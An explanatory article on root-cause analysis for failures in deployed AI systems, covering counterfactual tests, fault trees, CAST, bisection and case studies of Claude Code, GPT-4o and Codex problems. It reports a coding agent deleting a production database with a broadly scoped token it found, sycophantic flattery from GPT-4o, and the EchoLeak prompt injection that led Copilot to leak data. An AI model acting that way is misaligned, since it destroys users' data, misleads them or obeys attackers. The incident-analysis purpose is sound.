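# Root-cause analysis of failures in deployed AI systems, including sabotage and data poisoning

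## Failures, causes and root causes in AI systems

Root-cause analysis means tracing a failure back through the conditions that produced it, far enough to prevent it from happening again. Engineers developed it for aircraft, refineries and production lines, and investigators now apply it to AI systems that write software, answer customers and change live databases. The cause they find is usually a bug, a bad update or a system unsuited to its task, but occasionally it is a person or an AI system acting on purpose.

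A case from the spring of 2026 gives an idea of the work. In early March the AI company Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant. Users found it less intelligent than before and, as the weeks went on, forgetful, repetitive and prone to odd choices of tools. The trouble could have come from any of seven layers:

- Training data, the text and other material from which a model learns. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of an OpenAI model that could reproduce New York Times articles because it had trained on them.
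- The training process, meaning the methods and rewards that shape the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rash of goblins and gremlins in its models' answers to a reward that favoured metaphors with creatures in them.
- Model weights, the numbers that training leaves behind and with which the running model computes. Developers sometimes edit weights directly, and some of these edits have lowered a model's scores on several benchmarks.
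- Serving infrastructure, the machines and routing software that run the model for its users. Three bugs at this layer intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One of them, InfoQ (2025) reported, was a routing error.
- Product settings and prompts, the defaults and standing instructions that a company wraps around the model. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok (the instruction sent along with every conversation) led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
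- Tools, the programs and accounts through which a model acts. A support agent that hits a rate limit when it looks up a customer's orders may fall back on generic advice.
- Use, meaning what people ask for and in what setting. The researcher Buck Shlegeris told an agent to log in to another computer on the local network and walked away. The agent went on to make system changes that left the machine unusable.

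Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces all the Claude Code problems to three separate, overlapping changes in the product layer. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long delays. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to discard old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug made the software discard it again on every later turn. On April 16, it added a prompt instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and erratic decline.

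### Failure, incident, contributing cause, root cause

A failure is behaviour of a deployed AI system that departs from what its users or operators were entitled to expect. It can happen even when nothing breaks. For example, the lower reasoning default worked as Anthropic intended, but the company later called it the wrong tradeoff.

An incident is an event in which a failure caused harm or nearly did, though official definitions differ on whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD and the EU's AI Act limit the term to harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near misses. California's SB 53 covers some events in which a model deceives its developer and so raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. An investigator who follows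 the narrower definitions will therefore never examine some failures that offer lessons without anyone having been harmed.

A contributing cause is a condition without which the failure would not have happened, or would have been less likely or less severe. A root cause is a contributing cause deep enough that correcting it prevents the failure from recurring. A failure may have several root causes.

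ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins show the difference between a contributing cause and a root cause. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality that produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions in its GPT-5.4 Thinking model dropped, so the personality was a contributing cause. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Creature metaphors had been rewarded only under the Nerdy prompt, but they had also become more common in answers without it, and some of those answers had probably been reused as training examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone worked this out. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which corrects the root cause if the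 diagnosis is right. OpenAI's post about the problem gives no figures for a model trained after both changes.

### The counterfactual test and where it breaks

The standard test for a cause is to remove the condition, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the failure still happens. The best-known philosophical version of this idea is David Lewis's 1973 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes as the most thoroughly elaborated of its kind. In its simplest form, event E depends causally on event C if E would not have occurred had C not occurred. Lewis had to reason about merely possible worlds, but a software company can sometimes run the comparison. Anthropic deleted lines of its system prompt one at a time, reran a set of evaluations, and found that the instruction to be brief lowered performance on one of them by 3%. Weeks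 of earlier testing on a narrower set had found no problem, so the result also depends on how well the tester can measure the failure.

The test fails when two sufficient causes act at once. Suppose that either the lost reasoning or the word limit alone would have spoiled a certain answer. Removing only the word limit leaves the answer bad, and so does restoring only the reasoning, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Pre-emption creates a similar problem, because one cause does the damage before a second one can, and if the first is removed, the second does the damage instead. Philosophers have proposed many repairs, but Hitchcock (2007) finds none of them entirely satisfactory. Engineers work around the problem by starting with a clean system and adding each suspected cause back alone. This exposes two sufficient causes but misses causes that do harm only in combination, so a careful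 investigator tests both ways.

Testing can also miss a cause when an unrelated change suppresses its effects. A change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the March 26 bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff did not see it even when they tried the builds that customers had.

The other weak point is that many causes in AI systems only make a failure more frequent. If a failure occurs at rate *p₀* without the suspected cause and *p₁* with it, the share of failures in excess of the old rate is (*p₁* − *p₀*)/*p₁*. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, so *p₁* was 2.75 times *p₀*. About 64% of the uses after the launch were therefore in excess of the old rate, but nothing marks which ones. Even the 64% can be attributed to the new model only if nothing else changed at the same time. For a single bad answer, a percentage may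 be the best available answer to "would it have happened anyway?", which is why the definition of a contributing cause includes conditions that made the failure more likely.

### Tools from engineering

The simplest inherited method is the five whys, which Toyota made famous. An investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why of each answer, for about five rounds. For the March 26 bug, the chain might run as follows. Claude Code seemed forgetful because its earlier reasoning was missing. The reasoning was missing because the software cleared it on every turn. The software did so because of a mistake in a change meant to save money on idle sessions. The mistake reached customers because human and automated reviewers missed it. The automated reviewer missed it at least partly because it lacked enough of the surrounding code. When Anthropic later gave its Opus 4.7 model the other relevant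 repositories, the model found the bug, though the older Opus 4.6 did not. The chain is useful but rather arbitrary, because another investigator could have asked at the fourth step why staff had not noticed the problem in their own work, and would have reached a different answer.

A fault tree shows the separate branches of causes that can lead to a failure. The analyst writes the failure at the top and works down through OR gates, where any one condition below is enough, and AND gates, where all of them are necessary. For example, "Claude Code gives a worse answer" sits above an OR gate with three branches. The first is the lower reasoning default. The second is an AND gate that joins an idle session to the faulty clearing code. The third joins the brevity instruction to other prompt changes, because Anthropic found that the combination caused the harm. If the conditions are independent,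 the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it, and the probability at an OR gate with three branches is 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)(1 − *p₃*). Sidhu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Simon Mylius that used language models to propose causes for such trees from reports of AI incidents.

Fault trees date from a time when accidents were mostly caused by broken parts. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks this assumption is out of date. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that software rarely breaks; it does what its developers intended, but that behavior turns out to be unsafe in the surrounding system. Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a management board, issues commands based on its model of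 the process it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Losses occur when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, such as a maximum pressure. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the method for investigating accidents using STAMP.

Leveson's worked example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside, but it did, and gas built up. When the liquid in a neighbouring vessel rose too high, a protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, as designed, which also trapped the gas. No protective device failed before the reactor burst, so a search for a broken part would have found nothing. Many accident reports would have stopped at operator error, since the operators had added heat when the reactor was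 already too hot. An analyst using CAST goes on to ask why that seemed right to them. They had no training in start-up, their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the automatic controls were set up for normal running. Above the operators' level, nobody had repeated the original safety tests, although the composition of the catalyst had changed over the years.

CAST deliberately avoids blame, and *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents do, describes it as asking why and how rather than who. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends it for serious AI incidents and lists earlier uses on the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima disaster. Its fit with AI systems is less certain. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that developers specify an AI system largely by examples rather than procedures, so an analyst may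 have no written constraint to check the behaviour against. CAST is easier to apply to the surrounding organisation. Anthropic's remedies after the Claude Code trouble, for example, included having more staff use the exact public build and running evaluations on every prompt change, both of which repair what Leveson calls feedback.

### Where the inquiry stops

Every cause has causes of its own, which is an old objection to the idea of a root cause. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that finding the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a pragmatic rule for ending the analysis. If so, the "root" depends on the investigator as much as on the accident. An engineer may stop at the faulty line of code, a manager at the review process, a regulator at commercial pressure to ship, and a lawyer at a party that can pay damages.

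The best reply is to accept most of this and choose the stopping rule openly. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter from a handbook on accident reporting, uses counterfactual reasoning to identify the causal factors of a single incident, and defines root causes as those that threaten future safety. An inquiry can then stop at a condition that somebody can correct and whose correction would prevent the failure from recurring. This makes the finding a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. For example, the explanation that the Nerdy personality caused the goblins failed when GPT-5.5 produced more of them.

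Even with this reply, the rule relies on an unstated judgement about which corrections are worth making. Never launching the product would also have prevented the failure, but nobody wants that as a finding. The rule also makes the root cause depend on which party can act, which is tolerable for prevention but makes the rule a poor guide to blame.

### Why AI systems are harder

Failures in AI systems can be harder to reproduce than failures in older machines. A language model usually draws each next word at random from a set of weighted options, so identical requests can get different answers, and one good answer does not rule out a fault. If a fault spoils 2% of answers, 50 repetitions will miss it 36% of the time, and it takes 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) advises investigators to fix the random seed, the number that determines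 the draw. That helps to reproduce a known failure, but measuring how often it occurs still takes many draws. The same random variation also hides faults from the companies that run these systems. In both of its cases, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

The March 26 bug was in ordinary software, where an engineer could point to it, but a behaviour learned in training has no line of code that produces it. It is spread through the weights and may have no single origin even in the model's history. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, the company concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the flattery.

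The parts of an AI system may also have different owners. One company may train the model, another build the application, a third host the data and a fourth give the instructions. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident are scattered among these parties, and no single party sees them all. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, warns insurers that the causal trail may lead outside the policyholder's systems.

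### The framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan

Ezell and colleagues designed their scheme for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools. It adapts human-factors methods from aviation and sorts causes into three groups. System factors are the same in every use and include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the deployment and include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors, a term that does not imply a human-like mind, are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted during the incident. These errors are the most immediate causes of the harm and result from system and contextual factors.

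The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was working on a task in a staging environment (a copy for testing). Railway hosted the database, and Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a command to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to the entire account, and Railway's API carried out deletions immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them.

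| Group | Contributing cause | What its removal would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| System | Nothing in the agent's scaffolding stopped a destructive command | The request would not have gone out |
| Contextual | The token gave access to the entire account | A token limited to staging could not have reached the production volume |
| Contextual | The interface deleted at once, with no undo | PocketOS could have reversed the deletion within 48 hours |
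| Cognitive | The agent treated deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem | The agent would have had no reason to send the request |

All four rows pass the counterfactual test, and the root cause depends on who is asking. Railway has extended the 48-hour undo window to its API, and Abdelwahab says the issue can no longer happen. That is probably true of data loss for Railway's customers, but the change does not stop an agent from deleting things to get past an obstacle. The same agent could do the same damage on a host without an undo window. Railway's post also promotes the company's safeguards, and it naturally focuses on the causes that Railway could fix.

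Sources disagree even about the size of the harm. According to the AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent deleted all backups and significant data loss followed. Abdelwahab writes that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data. As the host, Railway was in a better position to know, but it also had more reason to play down the damage.

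None of the framework's categories fits a fault in serving infrastructure, such as the bugs of August 2025. It also has no separate category for management decisions, such as Railway's choice of a token-creation page that did not make the narrower options obvious, even though Leveson ranks such decisions highest among causes. The list of categories is explicitly incomplete, and the framework is meant to produce hypotheses that need evidence. Its worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's text for a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. The public facts fit both explanations, and distinguishing between them would require the agent's logs and reasoning.

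## Eliminating causes layer by layer

The framework of Ezell and colleagues produces hypotheses, which an investigator still has to test. The usual method is hierarchical elimination, which rules out possible causes layer by layer, from broad groups such as the serving infrastructure down to single components. It suits a system with one fault, but the best-documented investigations of AI systems mostly found several.

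### The procedure

1. Fix the symptom and its time window. Nobody can test "Claude got worse", but an engineer can count the answers to English questions that contain Thai characters, and note the day on which the count rose. *Debug production safely*, a course for programmers, asks for a link to the evidence and the name of the observer beside every entry in the timeline.
2. List the possible causes by layer, including every change that went live shortly before the symptom appeared.
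3. Compare affected traffic with unaffected traffic, because the true cause has to explain both. When ChatGPT began to mention goblins, OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread fairly evenly across its answers. The concentration in one personality suggested something in the company's own training.
4. Halve the candidates with each test. If the candidates are successive versions of a program, programmers call this bisection. They run the version in the middle, look for the symptom, and discard the half that cannot contain the change from good to bad.
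5. Confirm by reversing the suspected change. If the symptom goes away when engineers withdraw the change and comes back when they restore it, coincidence is hard to believe.

Bisection needs few tests because each one halves the number of suspect changes. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 12.4 releases a week of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, with about seven code changes in each. Two weeks of releases therefore contain some 180 changes, and eight conclusive tests are enough to find the one that introduced a symptom. That change may not explain the symptom, however. In a letter published in Kode Vicious's column *Divide and Conquer*, a reader complains that newer developers often stop there, knowing only that something broke between two versions.

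The same idea works on whole layers if the investigator can keep the others unchanged. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did this for the harness, or scaffolding, around a model. They hosted one fixed model on their own server and ran it with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming agent from Alibaba, on 50 tasks, each attempted twice. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while the later releases used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls. Changes to how the harness handled context and connected to the model were most often associated with a loss of quality. Users who notice such losses usually blame the model, so their complaints are better evidence of a fault than of which layer caused it.

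### Which cause to check first

Tests vary enormously in the effort they take: reading a deployment log may take minutes, while retraining a model may take weeks. If exactly one cause is responsible and every test is conclusive, checking causes in descending order of probability divided by test effort minimizes the total effort on average. Breese and Heckerman (2013) applied this rule to faulty printers in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, a Microsoft paper that first appeared in 1996. Lín (2013), in another paper called *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, traces the rule to work by Smith and Bellman in the 1950s.

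Suppose that an assistant gives bad answers and that there are three candidates:

| Possible cause | Probability | Hours to test | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Routing error | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Fault in the training data | 0.2 | 10 | 0.02 |

The investigator runs every test up to and including the one that finds the cause. The expected time for an order is therefore the sum of *pᵢ*(*c₁* + … + *cᵢ*) over all the causes, where *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th cause checked and *cᵢ* is the time its test takes. The rule's order is routing, prompt, training data, which takes 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = 4.4 hours on average. Starting with the prompt change because it is the most likely cause takes 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = 4.5 hours on average.

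The proof compares adjacent tests. Testing the prompt before the routing wastes two hours whenever the routing is at fault, or 0.6 hours on average. Testing the routing before the prompt wastes one hour whenever the prompt is at fault, or 0.5 hours on average. Any order that breaks the rule contains an adjacent pair in the slower order. Swapping that pair saves time on average, so the original order cannot be the fastest.

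This saves only six minutes. The position of the slowest test matters far more, since checking the training data first would raise the average to 11.8 hours. The rule therefore leaves rare causes that are slow to test until the end. These usually include sabotage and data poisoning, and leaving them until then is a reasonable use of the investigator's time. But the rule doesn't account for harm that continues in the meantime, or for tests that become harder to run later. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, a ten-hour test may become impossible. An investigator can avoid this by copying the logs at once and reading them last.

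There is also a temptation at the end of the queue. Once the prompt and the routing are clear, only the training data is left, and ten hours of testing to confirm it can look like a waste. Skipping the test is sound only if the list was complete. (How probable sabotage is after ordinary causes drop out is a separate question, and it depends on base rates.)

The probabilities for each layer are uncertain. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. They attributed about 60% to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), 20% to infrastructure, 16% to model configuration and 4% to operations. Another Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), identifies infrastructure as the main cause. Some of the difference may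 come from how each study separates the engine from infrastructure.

Neither result applies well to a subtle decline in quality. About 74% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied produced a plain server error, which monitoring can catch. By contrast, *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of 929 bugs in five inference engines, where over 35% caused no crash, only symptoms such as wrong output or a hang. The Microsoft engineers also recorded only one cause for each incident, choosing the one mentioned first in the incident summary if there were several, so their figures cannot show how often the one-fault assumption holds.

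Breese and Heckerman defended that assumption by arguing that two components of a device are unlikely to fail at the same time. This is reasonable for a printer but doubtful for a product that changes twice a day. Suppose that one release in fifty introduces a fault and that each fault lasts four weeks. At Codex's rate of release, whenever there was at least one fault, the chance of there being another would be about 42%. The one-in-fifty figure is invented, but even at one in two hundred the chance would be about 12%.

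If several faults can occur independently, a computer can still find the best order quickly. Lín proves that the problem is NP-hard if the faults depend on each other, which means roughly that no known method stays fast as the list grows. Even guaranteeing an order that costs less than four times the minimum is NP-hard. Some tests share preparatory work, as when a mechanic has to open a machine before checking anything inside it. Lín also reports that the cheapest order remains easy to find as long as these shared costs branch like a tree, which supports working by layers.

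### August 2025: three bugs in the infrastructure

In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and found three bugs.

| Bug | Began | Models | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Fix deployed from September 4 |
| Corruption | August 25 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Rolled back on September 2 |
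| Compiler | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Rolled back on September 4 for Haiku, September 12 for Opus |

The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the number of misrouted requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Routing was also "sticky", so users sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Some users got one bad answer after another while most noticed nothing, and users' reports contradicted each other.

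Comparing affected with unaffected traffic would have helped with part of this. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and also sells it through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The corruption and compiler bugs arose on Google's TPU chips and did not reach the outside clouds. The routing bug did, though it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Of the three bugs, only the routing bug could therefore have caused a bad answer on Amazon's cloud, while any of them could have affected someone using Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic in the last days of August.

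Rolling back changes would have misled an investigator who assumed there was only one fault. Rolling back the corrupting change on September 2 left the routing bug active on Sonnet 4, so the model would have improved without fully recovering, and the investigator might have rejected a correct diagnosis. Undoing the load-balancing change would have removed most of the misrouting and made that change look like the root cause, although requests had been misrouted for more than three weeks before it. It was a contributing cause that made an existing fault more frequent. Anthropic did not immediately connect it with the jump in complaints on the day it was made.

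The compiler bug is harder still, because a repair exposed it. Claude computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for TPUs converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed the symptom in one setting and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, believing that they had dealt with the root cause. Removing it exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A bisection would have stopped at the August rewrite, even though the remaining error was in the approximate method.

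Anthropic's evaluations missed these failures for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may not reveal it. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The compiler bug's behavior also changed depending on the surrounding operations and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but sensibly withdrew the change there as a precaution, so it remains unclear whether that model ever had the bug.

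### Spring 2026: six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In the Claude Code case, Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API, which gives developers direct access to the same models, was unaffected. That ruled out the weights and the serving infrastructure and left the product layer. The company still needed until April 20 to find and undo the lower reasoning default of March 4, the clearing bug of March 26 and the brevity instruction of April 16.

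The faults overlapped less than the complaints suggest. The lower reasoning default and the clearing bug were both active for 12 days, until Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. It fixed the clearing bug on April 10, and none of the three faults was active for the next six days, until the brevity instruction arrived. If Anthropic could have rerun any day's version with a conclusive test, and had bisected between a good version from March 1 and a bad one from April 18, it would have started at the midpoint, March 25. That version was bad, and the search would have ended at the reasoning default. Fixing the default would have left the product faulty, so Anthropic would have needed a second search to find the clearing bug and a third to find the brevity instruction.

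Symptoms did not separate the causes either. The clearing bug made Claude forgetful, but it also forced the system to process old text again, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. An investigator who sorted reports by symptom would have opened two investigations into one bug. Different faults could also produce the same symptom. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, in which Claude shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. A lower reasoning setting could cause that shift. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that a later model, Opus 4.8, took 54.4 actions per task in Claude Code at a very high setting and 31.3 at the lowest, and inspected files more at higher settings. But a model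 that keeps losing its earlier reasoning might also start editing too soon, so the audit is weak evidence about the cause of the decline, even though it is good evidence that the decline was real.

Each change had passed Anthropic's own tests. The lower default reduced intelligence only slightly on internal evaluations, but users minded more than the score implied. The clearing bug passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was a company-only test of message queuing, and the other was the change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

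The brevity instruction shipped on April 16, the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Until Anthropic reversed the instruction on April 20, Claude Code users never saw Opus 4.7 without it, so comparing answers from before and after April 16 would have mixed the effects of the two changes. When Anthropic tested the prompt line by line, the 3% loss also appeared in the older Opus 4.6, which is strong evidence that the new model did not cause it.

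Some users still doubted the diagnosis. InfoQ reports that one of them found the brevity wording still in the prompt after the announced reversal, and got better results by using a script he or she wrote to counteract it. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's explanation. But the script countered five supposed failings at once, so the improvement cannot show which of them mattered.

### April 2025: a cause in the training process

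When the cause lies in training, reversal is still possible but much less informative. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect and began restoring the previous model on Monday.

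OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about. Engineers test many small training changes independently, then combine them in one model. This update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. At this stage, the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

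Restoring the old model confirmed that the update was responsible, but didn't show which of its changes caused the problem. To separate the effects of even the three named changes properly, OpenAI would have to train six new models to cover all eight combinations, since it already had the models with none and all of them. It reports no such experiment and calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), then within days published a fuller explanation that attributed the problem to the combination of changes. The second explanation is more plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it.

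The Sunday-night prompt change illustrates the common error of assuming that a failure began in the layer where a fix worked. An instruction can suppress a habit that training produced, so a successful prompt fix does not show that the prompt was the cause.

Before the launch, standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched it based on the trial's results. The trial partly measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

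Training records can sometimes replace the missing experiments. In the goblin case, OpenAI compared how each reward had scored answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison required no retraining. It works when a program can count the symptom, which is much harder for sycophancy than for creature words.

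### What elimination needs

Elimination gives the right answer only if the list of possible causes is complete, the tests are reliable and the faults do not mask each other.

An investigation of Codex in October 2025 was unusually thorough but probably failed because its list of possible causes was incomplete. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of the Codex team, describes how the team spent a week proposing causes and ruling out or fixing them one by one. They moved all OpenAI staff to the public setup, reviewed over 100 changes to one interface and ran evaluations on every version from 0.40 onwards. They ruled out web search, recent prompt changes and two stray line breaks in each request. They did find some faults, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. They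 found no single large cause and concluded that a combination of smaller ones was responsible.

At least one more fault was present all along, and Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to a security measure that shipped on October 1 in version 0.43. The measure deleted settings that other software uses to find its libraries, before the main program started. On some machines, programs that Codex launched then switched to slower methods without an error message. Fitch measured an 11-fold slowdown in one mathematical test and reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times where work moved from graphics chips to ordinary processors. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026, a day after Fitch reported it, and credited Fitch in the release notes.

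The team's evaluations covered version 0.43 and showed no loss, probably because the test machines did not depend on those settings. Its engineers had also seen the model retry tasks with longer and longer time limits and attributed this to persistence, but slow libraries could have produced the same pattern. Fitch's page also advertises Fitch's skills and does not establish how many users had the problem, so the problem may not have been the main reason for the complaints. But it was not on the list the team was working through. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* makes the general point that troubleshooting methods work poorly without solid knowledge of the particular system. Anthropic's account left out a possible cause that Claude Code users had raised. According to InfoQ, they complained that the program handed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected.

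An incomplete list of causes can end an investigation with no answer, as it nearly did here. Worse, it can lead investigators to blame the wrong cause only because it is the last one left on the list.

Reliable tests are the condition engineers can do most about. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out that people often compare two versions of a model by their total scores, as if the scores were independent, although both versions answered the same questions. Suppose each version gets about half of 10,000 questions right, and they differ on 1,000. The old version alone is right on 550 of these and the new one alone on 450, so accuracy has fallen by one percentage point. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.7 points, and the fall looks like noise. But if neither version were better, the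 1,000 differing results should split like tosses of a fair coin, which would give 550 or more heads less than one time in a thousand. With this method, the Amazon researchers could detect real losses of 0.3%. They also advise dropping questions on which the two versions are unlikely to differ, since these use compute and add little information.

Statistical analysis can't detect a failure that the test questions never provoke, which was the problem in the sycophancy and idle-session cases. Small error rates also compound during a search. If each of eight tests in a bisection is right 95% of the time, all eight are right only 66% of the time.

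The most damaging error is to eliminate an actual cause, because nobody goes back to it. In the earlier example, suppose that the prompt change, if faulty, spoils 2% of answers. A test of 50 repetitions would then miss the fault 36% of the time. After a clean result, the prompt change still has a 26% probability of being the cause, compared with 44% for the routing error and 29% for the training data. It is better to lower the prompt change's probability than to eliminate it, and then apply the ordering rule again with the new numbers.

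Even with a complete list of possible causes and good tests, a test of one cause gives the wrong result while another change is masking it. The December workaround and the altered display of reasoning both masked causes in this way. An investigator could in principle test every combination of settings, but the number of combinations doubles with each added setting. The Codex team removed over 60 switches for optional features during its investigation. Sixty switches have about a billion billion combinations, too many to test, so removing them was the only practical option.

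## Finding the decisive step in an AI agent's run

Elimination works best on failures that recur, because engineers can count them before and after a change. If an AI agent fails a task only once, there is a single run to study. The investigator has to find where that run went wrong by reading its trace, the stored record of what the agent received, wrote and did.

### What a trace contains

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected traces that are about as complete as outsiders can make them. For every step, they stored which agent acted, all the text it received, the text it produced, and each tool call with its arguments, result and status. They also kept the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the code that connects them. Some traces include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

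The visible error often appears long after the mistake that caused it, because each step takes earlier output as its input. An agent may copy a wrong figure from a web page at step 3, and the figure may pass through a calculation, a summary and a draft before anybody notices it in the report at step 40. Every step in between can be faultless. Runs can also be very long. The cybersecurity runs that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model can't process that much text at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier steps with a summary, a process called compaction. A mistake in the summary looks like an established fact, and the model may no longer have the evidence against it.

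Sometimes a later error matters more than the first one. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that loses information during a search. Later agents can notice the gap and search again. But if one of them invents the missing content, the others have little reason to check it, and the invention ends up in the answer.

### Two definitions of the decisive error

The decisive error is the earliest mistake in a run whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Let *τ* be the whole run and *Z*(*τ*) its outcome, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. If agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*, let *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run with that mistake replaced by a correct action, the earlier steps kept and the later ones adjusted. The mistake is decisive if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾)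 = 0. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

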